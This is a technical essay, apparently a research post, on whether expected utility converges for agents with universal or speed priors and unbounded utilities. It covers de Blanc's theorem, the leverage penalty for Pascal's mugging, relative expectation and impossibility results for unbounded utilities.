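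To prove this, call a string settled if U_L and U_U are both finite on it and differ by less than 1. Suppose infinitely many strings have no settled prefix, counting each string as a prefix of itself. Since there are only finitely many perceptions, infinitely many of these strings begin with the same perception. Infinitely many of those share their second perception, and so on. This argument, known as Kőnig's lemma, produces an infinite sequence with no settled prefix. But the bounds converge along every infinite sequence, so some prefix of this one is settled, which is a contradiction.

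Only finitely many strings therefore lack a settled prefix, and there is a number N such that every string of length N has one. Since there are finitely many strings of length N, U lies between the smallest of finitely many lower bounds and the largest of finitely many upper bounds. An algorithm can find N by checking all strings of length 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, so anyone with programs for U_L and U_U can compute explicit bounds on the utility.

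The topological version of this proof is shorter. Two sequences are close if they agree on a long prefix. Wyeth and Hutter call a utility continuous if, for every sequence x, the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of its values on the continuations of a prefix of x both converge to U(x) as the prefix grows. For a computable utility, these bounds lie between U_L and U_U, so they converge to U(x). With a finite alphabet, the space of infinite sequences is compact, and a continuous real-valued function on a compact space is bounded.

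Computable functions of real numbers are continuous for much the same reason. *Real Computation with Least Discrete Advice* (2008) explains that if a function jumps at x, finite approximations to x can't determine the function's value at x with an error smaller than the jump.

With an infinite alphabet, the proof fails where it assumes that infinitely many strings must share a first perception. For U(x) = x₁, the first perception determines the utility, but there are infinitely many possible first perceptions and their utilities have no upper bound.

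If the alphabet is finite and the upper bounds converge to the utility, the same argument shows that U is bounded above, whether or not the lower bounds converge. So if U is unbounded above on a finite alphabet, its upper bounds must fail to converge to it on at least one sequence, although its lower bounds may still converge.

The 2015 essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes a related requirement for utilities on infinite sequences of bits. The requirement is upper semicontinuity, which means that utility can't suddenly drop at the limit of a series of ever closer sequences. The essay separately assumes that utility is bounded, so that expected values converge. For utilities on sequences of bits, upper semicontinuity already implies an upper bound, so only the lower bound needs a separate assumption.

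### Counting the 1s before the first 0

Utilities with only one-sided bounds arise naturally if we turn an infinite alphabet into bits. We can encode the number n as n 1s followed by a 0, so that 3 becomes 1110. The utility U(x) = x₁ then becomes the number of 1s before the first 0. An infinite sequence of 1s encodes no number, because the first number never ends. We therefore have to choose a utility for it, and we choose 0.

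This utility is unbounded, since a sequence that begins with a million 1s and then a 0 has utility 1,000,000. The finite alphabet means that it can't be computable, and the bounds show where it fails:

| Prefix | Best lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +∞ |
| 111 | 0 | +∞ |
| 1110 | 3 | 3 |
| 11101 | 3 | 3 |

The lower bounds converge to the utility on every sequence, including the sequence of all 1s, where the bounds and the utility are all 0. The upper bounds converge to the utility on every sequence except that one, where they stay at +∞. The utility is lower semicomputable, which, as Wyeth and Hutter note, guarantees only lower semicontinuity. It isn't continuous at the sequence of all 1s, because the sequences 10…, 110…, 1110… approach that sequence while their utilities increase without limit.

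U is computably unbounded from above, and H(m) can be m ones followed by a zero. By de Blanc's theorem, expected utility is therefore undefined or +∞. Because U is never negative, expected utility is +∞ if the agent considers only computable environments.

For a prior based on program length we can check this without Busy Beaver numbers. Consider the environment that returns n 1s and then 0s forever, whatever the agent does. If n = 2^k, a program can compute n from k, so the environment's weight is at least C/k² for some C > 0, as in the proof for the prior m. The environment's contribution to the expected utility is therefore at least

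(C/k²) · 2^k,

which grows without limit as k increases. For k = 20 it is already about 2,600 times C, and for k = 40 about 690 million times C.

The divergence lasts until the agent perceives a 0. After 1110, for example, the utility is fixed at 3, but after any finite run of 1s the expected utility is still +∞. If the environment returns 1s forever, the agent's expected utility is infinite in every cycle, even though the utility of its complete history is 0. Giving the sequence of all 1s a different real utility would not remove the divergence. Assigning it +∞ would make the utility function continuous in an extended sense, but the expected utility would still be infinite because a universal prior gives this sequence positive probability.

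With this utility, an agent can lack a best policy even without uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows that each perception will be a copy of its action. If it chooses 1 in the first n cycles and then 0, it gets utility n. Choosing 1 for one more cycle is always better, but choosing 1 forever yields 0, so no policy is best. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* discusses a similar problem with a bounded utility, in which an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 for never pressing it. That utility is also uncomputable and discontinuous at the sequence in which the agent never presses the button. But its expected value always exists because it lies between −10 and 10, so discontinuity alone doesn't make expected utility diverge.

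Divergence doesn't require computable unboundedness. Let the utility be the total number of 1s in the whole sequence if that number is finite, and 0 if it is infinite. No prefix guarantees any positive utility, because infinitely many 1s may follow, so de Blanc's condition fails. But the environment that returns n 1s and then 0s forever still has utility n, so the calculation above still applies. De Blanc's proof also works for this utility, since it uses only one sequence for each m, and a program can generate a sequence with a utility of at least m without any guarantee about other continuations. A 0 no longer determines the utility, so after every finite history the agent may still perceive any number of further 1s, and its expected utility under a prior based on program length is always +∞.

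## Priors and utility functions for which the sum converges

De Blanc ends the 2009 paper with four ways to avoid the divergence: bounding the utility function, using an uncomputable one, considering fewer hypotheses, or letting utility depend on something other than perceptions. A fifth way is to use a prior without a computable lower bound, since the proof requires one and some priors over all computable hypotheses don't have it.

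### Bounded utility

De Blanc calls a bounded utility the simplest remedy, since the sum then always converges. The bound also limits how much unlikely hypotheses can affect the sum. If no utility exceeds 1000 in absolute value, hypotheses with a total probability of one in a million contribute at most 0.001.

A drawback of bounded utility functions is that very large stakes become hard to tell apart. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of n/(n + 10^10), which is always below 1. An agent can have 10^20 happy lives for certain, or take a gamble that yields 10^30 happy lives but leaves nobody alive with probability p. The two populations have utilities of about 1 − 10^(−10) and 1 − 10^(−20), so the gamble is better only if p is below about 10^(−10). The agent therefore turns down a population ten billion times larger to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for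 tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory timid if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

Replacing 10^10 with 10^100 in the formula makes utility almost proportional to n for any population below, say, 10^90. This moves the problem to larger populations but doesn't remove it, because every bounded utility must flatten out somewhere.

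Bounding utility also makes choices depend on lives that the agent can't affect. Suppose the agent is almost certain that the universe already contains 10^30 happy lives, but gives a probability of one in a million to there being only 10^10. Adding a billion more would raise utility by about 10^(−41) in the large universe and by about 0.024 in the small one. After weighting by probability, the small universe still contributes about 10^33 times as much to the expected gain, so the agent acts as if the small universe were the real one. A defender of bounded utility can accept this, since extra lives do most good where there are few, but the agent's choice then depends on facts about distant galaxies that seem irrelevant to it.

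The main defence of bounding utility is that the alternatives are no better. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain above a sure thing, however good. Expected utility theory is reckless if utility is unbounded above. For a sure thing with utility u and any probability p > 0, some outcome has utility greater than u/p, so a gamble with probability p of that outcome and utility 0 otherwise has expected utility greater than u.

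The foundations of expected utility theory also provide an argument for bounded utility. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, which yield both the agent's probabilities and its utilities, imply that utility is bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utilities, but they only guarantee that expected utility ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes, and an agent with a universal prior faces gambles with infinitely many.

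A utility function can be bounded and still add up value linearly. *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a post on LessWrong, considers giving each part of the universe a share of a fixed total weight, multiplying the value of what happens in each part by its share, and summing the results. (AIXI's discounted rewards have this form, with time steps as the parts.) If the value of each part is bounded, so is the total. The post objects that the universe may not come with such weights. If we invent them, we have to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another, for reasons unrelated to the experience itself.

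### Utility beyond perceptions, and fewer hypotheses

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply if utility depends on more than perceptions, and de Blanc leaves open whether a similar argument would. A similar argument does apply to many natural utility functions. For example, in the essay on unbounded utilities discussed earlier, utility is the number of happy lives, whether or not the agent perceives them, and its expected value is still infinite.

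More generally, suppose an algorithm can write, for any number v, a program for a hypothesis that agrees with the agent's data and has a utility of at least v. The proof for the prior m then applies to these hypotheses, so the terms grow without limit under a prior based on program length. This holds whether or not the agent would ever perceive the source of the utility.

Considering fewer hypotheses can work. Suppose an algorithm lists total functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The functions computable in polynomial time have such a list, for example. For any computable utility U, give fᵢ a weight proportional to

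2^(−i) / (1 + the largest |U(fᵢ(k))| for k ≤ i).

In the expected utility of input k, every term from i = k onwards is at most a constant times 2^(−i), so the sum converges for every input. This prior gives every function in the list a positive weight, with a positive lower bound that we can compute. The self-referential program that made expected utility diverge computes a function that isn't on the list.

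Shortening the list of functions does not by itself make the sum converge, because the weights must also fall fast enough as the utilities rise. Any reasonable class contains, for each k, the constant function that always returns 2^(2^k), and if its weight is C/k², the sum diverges for U(n) = n. A shorter list also means that the agent can never learn that it is in an excluded environment, even a simple one. If a 200-bit program generates the list, a program only a few bits longer computes fᵢ(i) + 1, which isn't on the list.

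### Kolmogorov complexity as a utility

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. For an infinite sequence of perceptions, we can take this to be the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. De Blanc states without proof that this utility is unbounded but that the expected utility of any policy is finite. This is true for some universal priors and false for others.

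If the agent follows a computable policy, the expected complexity of its perceptions is finite under the paper's example prior, which gives program i a weight of 2^(−i). A fixed program can compute all the agent's perceptions from i, so their complexity is at most K(i) + c, which is at most 2 log i + c′. The sum of 2^(−i) · (2 log i + c′) over all i converges, and dividing it by the total weight of the programs for total functions keeps it finite.

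However, the prior in de Blanc's example falls much faster than Solomonoff's. If we number programs in order of length, a 20-bit program has a number above a million, so its weight is below 2^(−1,000,000) instead of 2^(−20). This weakens the guarantee on how fast the agent learns. Suppose the agent predicts each bit of a sequence by a weighted majority vote among the deterministic hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which can never drop below the weight w of the true hypothesis, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For the 20-bit program, this limit is 20 mistakes under the weight 2^(−20), but more than a million under de Blanc's prior.

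With weights based on program length, de Blanc's claim fails. We have already seen from a lottery argument that the expected value of K under m is infinite, and a direct estimate shows how close it comes to converging. A number n has about log n binary digits, so K(n) is at most log n + 2 log log n + c. Since x · 2^(−x) decreases once x is above 2, putting this upper bound in place of K(n) gives

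K(n) · 2^(−K(n)) ≥ 2^(−c) / (n log n)

for all but finitely many n. There are 2^j numbers from 2^j up to 2^(j+1), and for each of them 1/(n log n) is at least 1/(2^(j+1) · (j + 1)). Each such block therefore adds at least 1/(2j + 2), and the sum over all j is infinite. It grows extremely slowly, though. The sum of 1/(n log n) only passes 10 when n has about 360,000 decimal digits.

The same holds for infinite sequences. An environment can return a self-delimiting code for n and then zeros forever. The complexity of this sequence differs from K(n) by at most a constant, so the expected utility is infinite.

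The Shannon entropy of m is the expected value of −log m(x), which equals the expected value of K(x) up to a constant. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that every universal probability on strings has infinite entropy. More generally, the paper proves that the sum of f(K(x)) · 2^(−K(x)) over all x is infinite for any computable function f from whole numbers to whole numbers that tends to infinity slowly enough that f(ℓ) · 2^(−ℓ) never increases once ℓ is large enough. The expected utility is therefore infinite even when the utility is log K(x) or log log K(x).

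To prove this, suppose that the sum is at most some number d. Dividing every term by d gives a semimeasure. It is lower semicomputable, because the estimates of K(x) only decrease, and f(ℓ) · 2^(−ℓ) never decreases as ℓ decreases. (A finite number of strings may need separate treatment.) Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), so f(K(x)) would be bounded, which is impossible because K is unbounded and f tends to infinity.

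### A utility that grows slower than every computable function

Some unbounded utilities have finite expected values under m. Let L(n) be the smallest value of K(k) among all k ≥ n. L never decreases, and it is unbounded because, for any t, only finitely many numbers have programs of at most t bits, so every number larger than all of these has complexity above t.

L grows more slowly than any computable function f that is unbounded and never decreases. Take f to have whole-number values, and let t = f(n). The first m with f(m) > t is greater than n, and a program can compute m from t, so L(n) ≤ K(m) ≤ 2 log t + c. For large n, this bound is far below f(n). On the variant of binary lambda calculus described earlier, L(n) is at most 51 for every n up to Graham's number.

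The proof that its expected value is finite rests on an algorithm that Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, uses to compare different versions of the Busy Beaver function. For a given s, it works as follows:

1. Start with N = 0, and approximate m(n) from below for all n in parallel.
2. Whenever the estimated total weight of the numbers above N exceeds 2^(−s), increase N so that it is above every number whose estimate is positive so far.

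Each increase moves N past numbers with a total weight of more than 2^(−s). The weights sum to at most 1, so there are fewer than 2^s increases. After the last increase, the numbers above N have a total weight of at most 2^(−s).

Anyone who knows s and the number of increases can find the final N by running the algorithm until it has made that many. The number of increases fits into s bits, so

K(N) ≤ s + 2 log s + c.

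By the definition of L, this is also an upper bound on L(n) for every n ≤ N. So L can exceed s + 2 log s + c only on numbers above N, whose total weight is at most 2^(−s).

Andreev is not concerned with utilities, but the rest is short. Consider the numbers for which L is above the bound for s but not above the bound for s + 1. They contribute at most

2^(−s) · (s + 1 + 2 log(s + 1) + c)

to the expected value of L. The sum of these contributions over all s converges.

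A utility function can grow more slowly than every unbounded, nondecreasing computable function f and still have infinite expected value. One example is 2^L(n), which grows this slowly because L(n) is eventually below log f(n) for every such f. Let n be the largest number with complexity at most t. All larger numbers are more complex, so L(n) = K(n), and the term for n in the expected value of 2^L is at least 2^(−K(n)) · 2^(K(n)) = 1. Increasing t gives infinitely many such n, so the expected value is infinite. For 2^(L/2), the estimate above still gives a convergent sum.

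An agent can't compute L, although it can approximate it from above. L also shares the drawback of bounded utilities, in an extreme form. One happy life and Graham's number of them would differ by at most 51 units, and most of that difference would come from very small populations. A bounded utility with a suitable constant can at least assign clearly different values to a million lives and a billion.

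### Speed priors

The modified prior in the discussion of Goetz's post made expected utility converge by dividing each hypothesis's weight by its utility. Speed priors have a similar effect without mentioning utility. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced the first one as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that gives a string x the weight

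S(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. They show that Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor if we replace 2^(−|p|) with 2^(−2|p|).

Neither paper is about expected utility, but we can apply the variant to single outputs by counting only programs that halt and taking t to be their running time. Suppose the utility of x is its length in bits. A program needs at least one step per bit, so its output is never longer than its running time. Program p therefore contributes at most

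2^(−|p|) · |x| / t(p, x) ≤ 2^(−|p|),

and by Kraft's inequality the expected utility is at most 1.

Expected utility is also finite under S in the earlier example, where utility is the number of 1s before the first 0. It was infinite under a prior based on program length. A program needs at least n + 1 steps to print n 1s and a 0, so expected utility under S is at most 1.

If utility is the numerical value of x in binary, the sum diverges again. A program of at most 2 log k + c bits can print a 1 followed by 2^k zeros, which is the number 2^(2^k). On any ordinary machine the running time is at most a polynomial in 2^k, say 2^(dk) for some constant d. This program contributes at least

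(C/k²) · 2^(2^k − dk)

to the expected utility, which grows without limit. With d = 2 and k = 10, the second factor is already 2^1004. Dividing by the running time offsets the length of the output, but the value of a binary number is exponential in its length.

The theorem doesn't rule out the convergent cases, because no computable function p̄ gives, for every program that halts, a positive lower bound on the weight S assigns to its output. Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. If p̄ existed, the recursion theorem would let us write a program g that computes p̄(g) and then prints more than 1/p̄(g) zeros. Any program needs more than 1/p̄(g) steps to print that string, so its weight is less than p̄(g), which contradicts the assumption that p̄(g) is a lower bound. If p̄(g) is 0, g instead prints a single zero and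 halts, which contradicts the assumption that p̄ is positive for every program that halts.

S has no computable floor, even though S itself is computable. An algorithm can compute the weight of a given string, although Filan and colleagues' upper bound on the time is doubly exponential. The floor, however, takes a program as its input, and we may have to run the program for an unknown length of time to find out which string it prints.

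A strict time limit wouldn't have the same effect. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) shows that the Shannon entropy is still infinite for a prior that weights each string by the shortest program that prints it within a set time. The divergence comes from long strings. If the limit allows enough time to copy out a string, every string of ℓ bits has a fast program of about ℓ + 2 log ℓ bits. The 2^ℓ strings of that length then have a total weight of at least C/ℓ² and contribute at least C/ℓ to the expected length, and the sum of C/ℓ over all ℓ is infinite. Under S, dividing by running time reduces each contribution by a factor of at least ℓ.

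These results, and a few that follow from them, fit into one table. The middle column is de Blanc's example applied to single outputs.

| Utility of x | Prior m | 2^(−i) for program i | Speed prior S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its numerical value | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Its length in bits | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |
| K(x) | Infinite | Finite | Finite |
| L(x) | Finite | Finite | Finite |

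The entries for K and L under S follow from the entry for length, because K(x) is at most a constant times the length of x plus another constant, and L(x) is at most K(x).

A convergent sum stays convergent after learning, because updating on an observation with prior probability q just multiplies the weights of the remaining hypotheses by 1/q. A comment on Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* makes a similar point in defence of unbounded utilities, which the commenter finds acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely.

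A speed prior can also learn well in some environments. Filan and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can estimate the environment's probabilities in polynomial time, up to a constant factor, then the expected loss of prediction with the speed prior S over n steps exceeds that of an ideal predictor by at most about √(n log n). In a deterministic environment of this kind, the number of errors grows only logarithmically. The drawback is a built-in bias toward worlds that take little computation. A hypothesis that needs 10^100 times as many steps as an equally short rival starts with 10^(−100) times the weight, and making up the difference takes about 332 bits of evidence.

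### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Another proposal reduces the probability of a hypothesis according to how many people the agent could affect if it were true. It comes from discussions of a thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives. In one version, the number is a googolplex (10^(10^100)).

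A short program can compute a googolplex, so a prior based on program length gives a stranger's promise to save a googolplex lives a probability far above one in a googolplex. The expected number of lives saved is then enormous. Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that the problem arises even without a mugger, because expected utility does not converge.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give much less weight to hypotheses in which one person can decide the fate of very many others. In a population of N people, only a handful can be in a position to decide the fate of all N. A person who knows nothing else about their position should therefore assign a probability on the order of 1/N to being one of that handful. Yudkowsky calls this factor a leverage penalty.

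To compare the leverage penalty with de Blanc's theorem, let N(f) be the number of people whose fate the agent decides if hypothesis f is true, and give f a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f))/N(f). If the utility at stake is at most b per person, the term for f is at most a constant times b · 2^(−K(f)), and the sum converges. Both factors are necessary. Yudkowsky points out that with the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N lives has an expected value of one life for every N, so the sum over all N is infinite.

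This prior has no computable lower bound, for the same reason that the speed prior has none: we can't know how large a hypothesis's penalty is without working out what it implies.

The penalty also has to match the utility function. If saving N people has a utility of N², dividing the probability by N leaves a factor of N, and the sum diverges. A stranger who promises one person a googolplex years of happiness escapes a penalty based on the number of people. Yudkowsky's more general version avoids this by counting events in a network of causes and effects, since a longer life contains more of them.

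Yudkowsky's main worry is that human senses could never supply enough evidence to change the agent's mind. An agent that began with a probability of one in a googolplex would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to believe the stranger, even if the stranger tore open the sky and showed it the machine that would save everyone. The agent would also have to reject ordinary science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but imply that our descendants could number a googolplex. The agent has to conclude that the equations are wrong, because if they were right, people alive today could affect too many others.

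The penalty is harmless for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10^(−68), which can be overcome by 226 bits of evidence, far less than a person's eyes take in each second.

For the larger numbers, Yudkowsky offers a partial reply. If a hole in the sky makes the stranger's claim a billion times more likely, its probability rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex of lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so the agent pays. Its behaviour depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. But Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory, because the agent pays while remaining almost perfectly certain that the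 stranger is lying.

Yudkowsky also suggests that an agent with limited computing power should respond to such evidence by reconsidering its prior. But the agent can foresee doing this. If it gives a probability of 10^(−12) to seeing a hole in the sky, and expects that it would then give the stranger's story a probability of one in a thousand, consistency requires it to give the story a probability of at least 10^(−15) now. With a googolplex of lives at stake, that is enough to bring back the original problem.

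An agent may remain reckless even when its prior penalises large utilities enough for the sum to converge. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours such priors but concedes that an agent with one could still accept some long-shot gambles.

*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* raises a different objection, about the total number of people. Suppose the agent cares equally about everyone and considers what would happen if all its copies followed the same policy. If there are N copies and every stranger they meet is lying, paying would cost many copies five dollars for nothing. But there might instead be N² copies, N of whom meet an honest stranger who can save N lives. There might also be N² copies who meet only liars, and so on. The verdict changes at every step, and the post compares it to the series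 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum. The leverage penalty gives no reason to expect a finite population.

The same gap appears without any copies, because the penalty applies only to people whose fate the agent decides. In a universe with N happy people far beyond the agent's reach, N(f) is zero or at most a few, so a short program for that universe keeps nearly its full weight. If utility counts these distant lives, every action has infinite expected utility. But the lives are the same whichever action the agent takes, so they would cancel if it compared two actions one hypothesis at a time.

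## Comparing actions without a finite expected utility

An agent can rank two actions without giving either of them a score of its own, by subtracting the utility of one from that of the other within each hypothesis. The philosopher Mark Colyvan turned this idea into a rule in 2008. The relative expectation of input a over input b is

the sum of p(f) · [U(f(a)) − U(f(b))] over all hypotheses f,

and the agent chooses a over b if this sum is positive.

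The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* illustrates the rule with the Petrograd game, which pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected utility, but the relative expectation of Petrograd over St Petersburg is 1. The rule still works if Petrograd instead pays 1 unit less when the first heads comes on the 100th flip. Neither game then pays more in every case, but the relative expectation is 1 − 2^(−99).

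### Relative expectation between untested inputs

Under the assumptions of de Blanc's 2007 theorem, relative expectation is undefined for any two untested inputs a and b. To show this, we can extend the self-referential program from the discussion of the computable floor to a pair of programs, g and g′. Their texts are identical except that a and b trade places, so each program can compute both numbers by the recursion theorem. Choose any t > 0, and let c be a whole number that is at least |U(0)|. On tested inputs, both programs return the observed values. On untested inputs, they work as follows:

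1. Each program computes p̄(g) and p̄(g′). Call the smaller one s.
2. If s is positive, it finds the first y with |Ū(y)| ≥ c + t/s. Otherwise it lets y = 0.
3. Program g returns y on input a and 0 on every other untested input. Program g′ returns y on input b and 0 on every other untested input.

Both programs halt on every input and agree with the data, so their functions are in S_I and s is positive. U(y) and U(0) therefore differ by at least t/s. In the relative expectation, the term for g is its probability times U(y) − U(0), and the term for g′ is its probability times U(0) − U(y), so the two terms have opposite signs. Each probability is at least s, so each term has an absolute value of at least t.

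Since t can be as large as we like, the series has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1. Some hypotheses assign enormous utility to a and others to b, and subtracting the utilities does not cancel these terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Martin Peterson found a similar failure in ordinary games of chance. Two games pay the same prizes, but the first adds a free St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on the second flip, and the second adds it if the first heads comes on the third. The first game is clearly better, since its chance of the bonus is 1/4 instead of 1/8. But the difference in value between the first game and the second is +∞ if the first heads comes on the second flip and −∞ if it comes on the third, so their relative expectation is undefined.

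If b is a tested input, every remaining hypothesis gives it the same utility. The relative expectation of a over b is then the expected utility of a minus a constant. If a is untested and utility is never negative, this is +∞, so the agent prefers any untested input to any tested one, however good the tested one was.

### Cutting off at a program length

The agent could ignore programs longer than L bits. Finitely many hypotheses remain, so every expected utility is finite, but the ranking of actions may depend on L. The numbers in this table are invented. Each row adds one hypothesis to the running total.

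| Program length | Utility of a | Utility of b | Weight × difference | Total | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | +1 | +1 | a |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | −5 | −4 | b |
| 7 | 12,800 | 0 | +100 | +96 | a |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −999,904 | b |

In each row, the newest program outweighs all the shorter ones together. Real universal machines behave like this at infinitely many lengths. Take U(n) = n, and let M(L) be the largest output that any hypothesis of at most L bits gives on either input. The weights sum to at most 1, so the programs shorter than L contribute at most M(L − 1) to the expected utility of either input. If M(L) were at most 4^L · M(L − 1) for every large L, M would stay below a computable function. But M outgrows every computable function, as the Busy Beaver function does. So for infinitely many L, some program of L bits contributes more than

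2^(−L) · 4^L · M(L − 1) = 2^L · M(L − 1),

which is more than 2^L times the most that all shorter programs could contribute.

Whether the ranking ever settles depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose a machine first computes f(a) and f(b), then halts only if the program has a permitted length. The length must be a multiple of some even number D if the program favours a, and D/2 bits more than such a multiple if it favours b. Any program can be padded to a permitted length with a bounded number of bits, so the machine is still universal. If D is large enough, D/2 extra bits are enough for a program that computes the previous record output, raises 2 to that power, and returns the result on the other input. The ranking therefore flips every D/2 bits from some length onwards.

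Another universal machine could require D extra bits only for programs that favour b. If D is large enough, a then ranks above b at every sufficiently large L, and requiring the extra bits for programs that favour a instead would reverse the ranking. Changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is usually harmless, but here it determines which action is best.

A length cut-off is a way of ignoring small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon recommended doing so in 1777, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. Applied to the weights 2^(−L), this threshold would exclude every program longer than 13 bits. A fixed threshold can also exclude every possible outcome. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one order must occur.

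In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen object more generally that no set of improbable outcomes has a special claim to be the one we ignore. We can apply their argument to two untested inputs, a and b. For any ε > 0, the hypotheses that favour b by more than some large enough amount have a total probability below ε. If the agent ignores them, the relative expectation of a over b becomes +∞, but if it instead ignores the hypotheses that favour a by a large amount, it becomes −∞.

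### Summing in a fixed order

A rule could also fix the order in which the agent adds the terms. The standard test case is the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004). If a coin first lands heads on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to ln 2 in the order of the tosses. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, other orders can make the series sum to any other number or diverge to +∞ or −∞.

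Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the tosses as the natural one. In their story, someone has written the payoffs on a stack of cards, one for each possible toss, and drops them. The cards are now in a different order, but the game is the same. Nover and Hájek also describe the Altadena game, which pays 1 unit more than Pasadena in every case. Altadena is obviously better, but neither game has an expected utility. Relative expectation ranks Altadena higher because every difference in payoff is 1.

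Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing such games by their weak expectation, the value that the average payoff is very likely to be close to after many plays. For the Pasadena game, this is ln 2. But Sprenger and Heesen point out that if the same person keeps playing, the average will still reach arbitrarily high and low values with probability 1.

The terms in the Pasadena game shrink to 0, but when an agent compares two untested inputs, a and b, over program hypotheses, the terms are unbounded, so no order of summation gives a finite sum. If the agent adds enough positive terms before each negative term, the running total tends to +∞, and a is infinitely better than b. Adding enough negative terms before each positive one gives −∞.

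Weak expectations don't help either. By a classical criterion, a weak expectation exists only if x times the probability that the payoff exceeds x in absolute value tends to 0 as x grows. The hypotheses in de Blanc's proof keep this product from tending to 0, because the probability of each multiplied by its utility is greater than 1 in absolute value.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, defends a rule with a less arbitrary order. The rule ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability of ε from each end, and takes the limit of the expected value of what is left as ε shrinks to 0. If the distribution is symmetric about some value v, the remaining outcomes above and below v balance at every step, so the rule gives v. Wilkinson argues that only this order has that property.

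Wilkinson's purpose is practical. In one model of the far future, isolated civilisations multiply across an expanding universe, and their lives may be good or bad on average. The probabilities of extreme total values therefore fall so slowly that every available action has an undefined expected value. In this model, relative expectation can't compare actions that change humanity's chance of survival, and weak expectation can't compare any actions. Wilkinson's rule can rank the actions if the agent applies it to the differences between two lined-up distributions. The rule also implies that the slightest increase in the chance of a future that is more likely good than bad outweighs any finite benefit now.

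The same rule fails for a universal prior. A hypothesis with probability p takes up an interval of width p on the line of outcomes. If p times its utility is at least t in absolute value, the sum changes by at least t as the cut-off passes that interval, unless outcomes at the other end cancel the change. The limit can therefore be finite only if the two ends match almost perfectly. Even if they do, switching to a universal machine that requires one more bit from every program with a negative utility would halve the probability of the bad outcomes, and the limit would become +∞.

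### Impossibility theorems

General theorems show why unbounded utilities cause trouble for so many rules. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) considers preferences between lotteries, without assuming that the agent has a numerical utility function or that it can compare every pair of lotteries. The first result needs three assumptions:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
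- **Unbounded utilities.** There are a baseline outcome X₀ and outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of X₀ or X₂ to a certainty of X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ to a certainty of X₂, and so on. It also prefers an even chance of X₀ or X₁ to a certainty of X₀.
- **Dominance.** If we replace every part of a mixture of lotteries with something better, the whole mixture becomes better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

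A lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. If we replace X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on, each replacement is an improvement. But the new lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and so on. This is the original lottery, so by dominance it is better than itself.

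If there are both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes, a weaker form of dominance is enough. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is better than that outcome too, and likewise for worse. Suppose the utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The products are

1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, 81/32, …

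If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative total, so the lottery is a mixture of lotteries worse than 0. If we leave the first term alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every total is positive, so the same lottery is also a mixture of lotteries better than 0.

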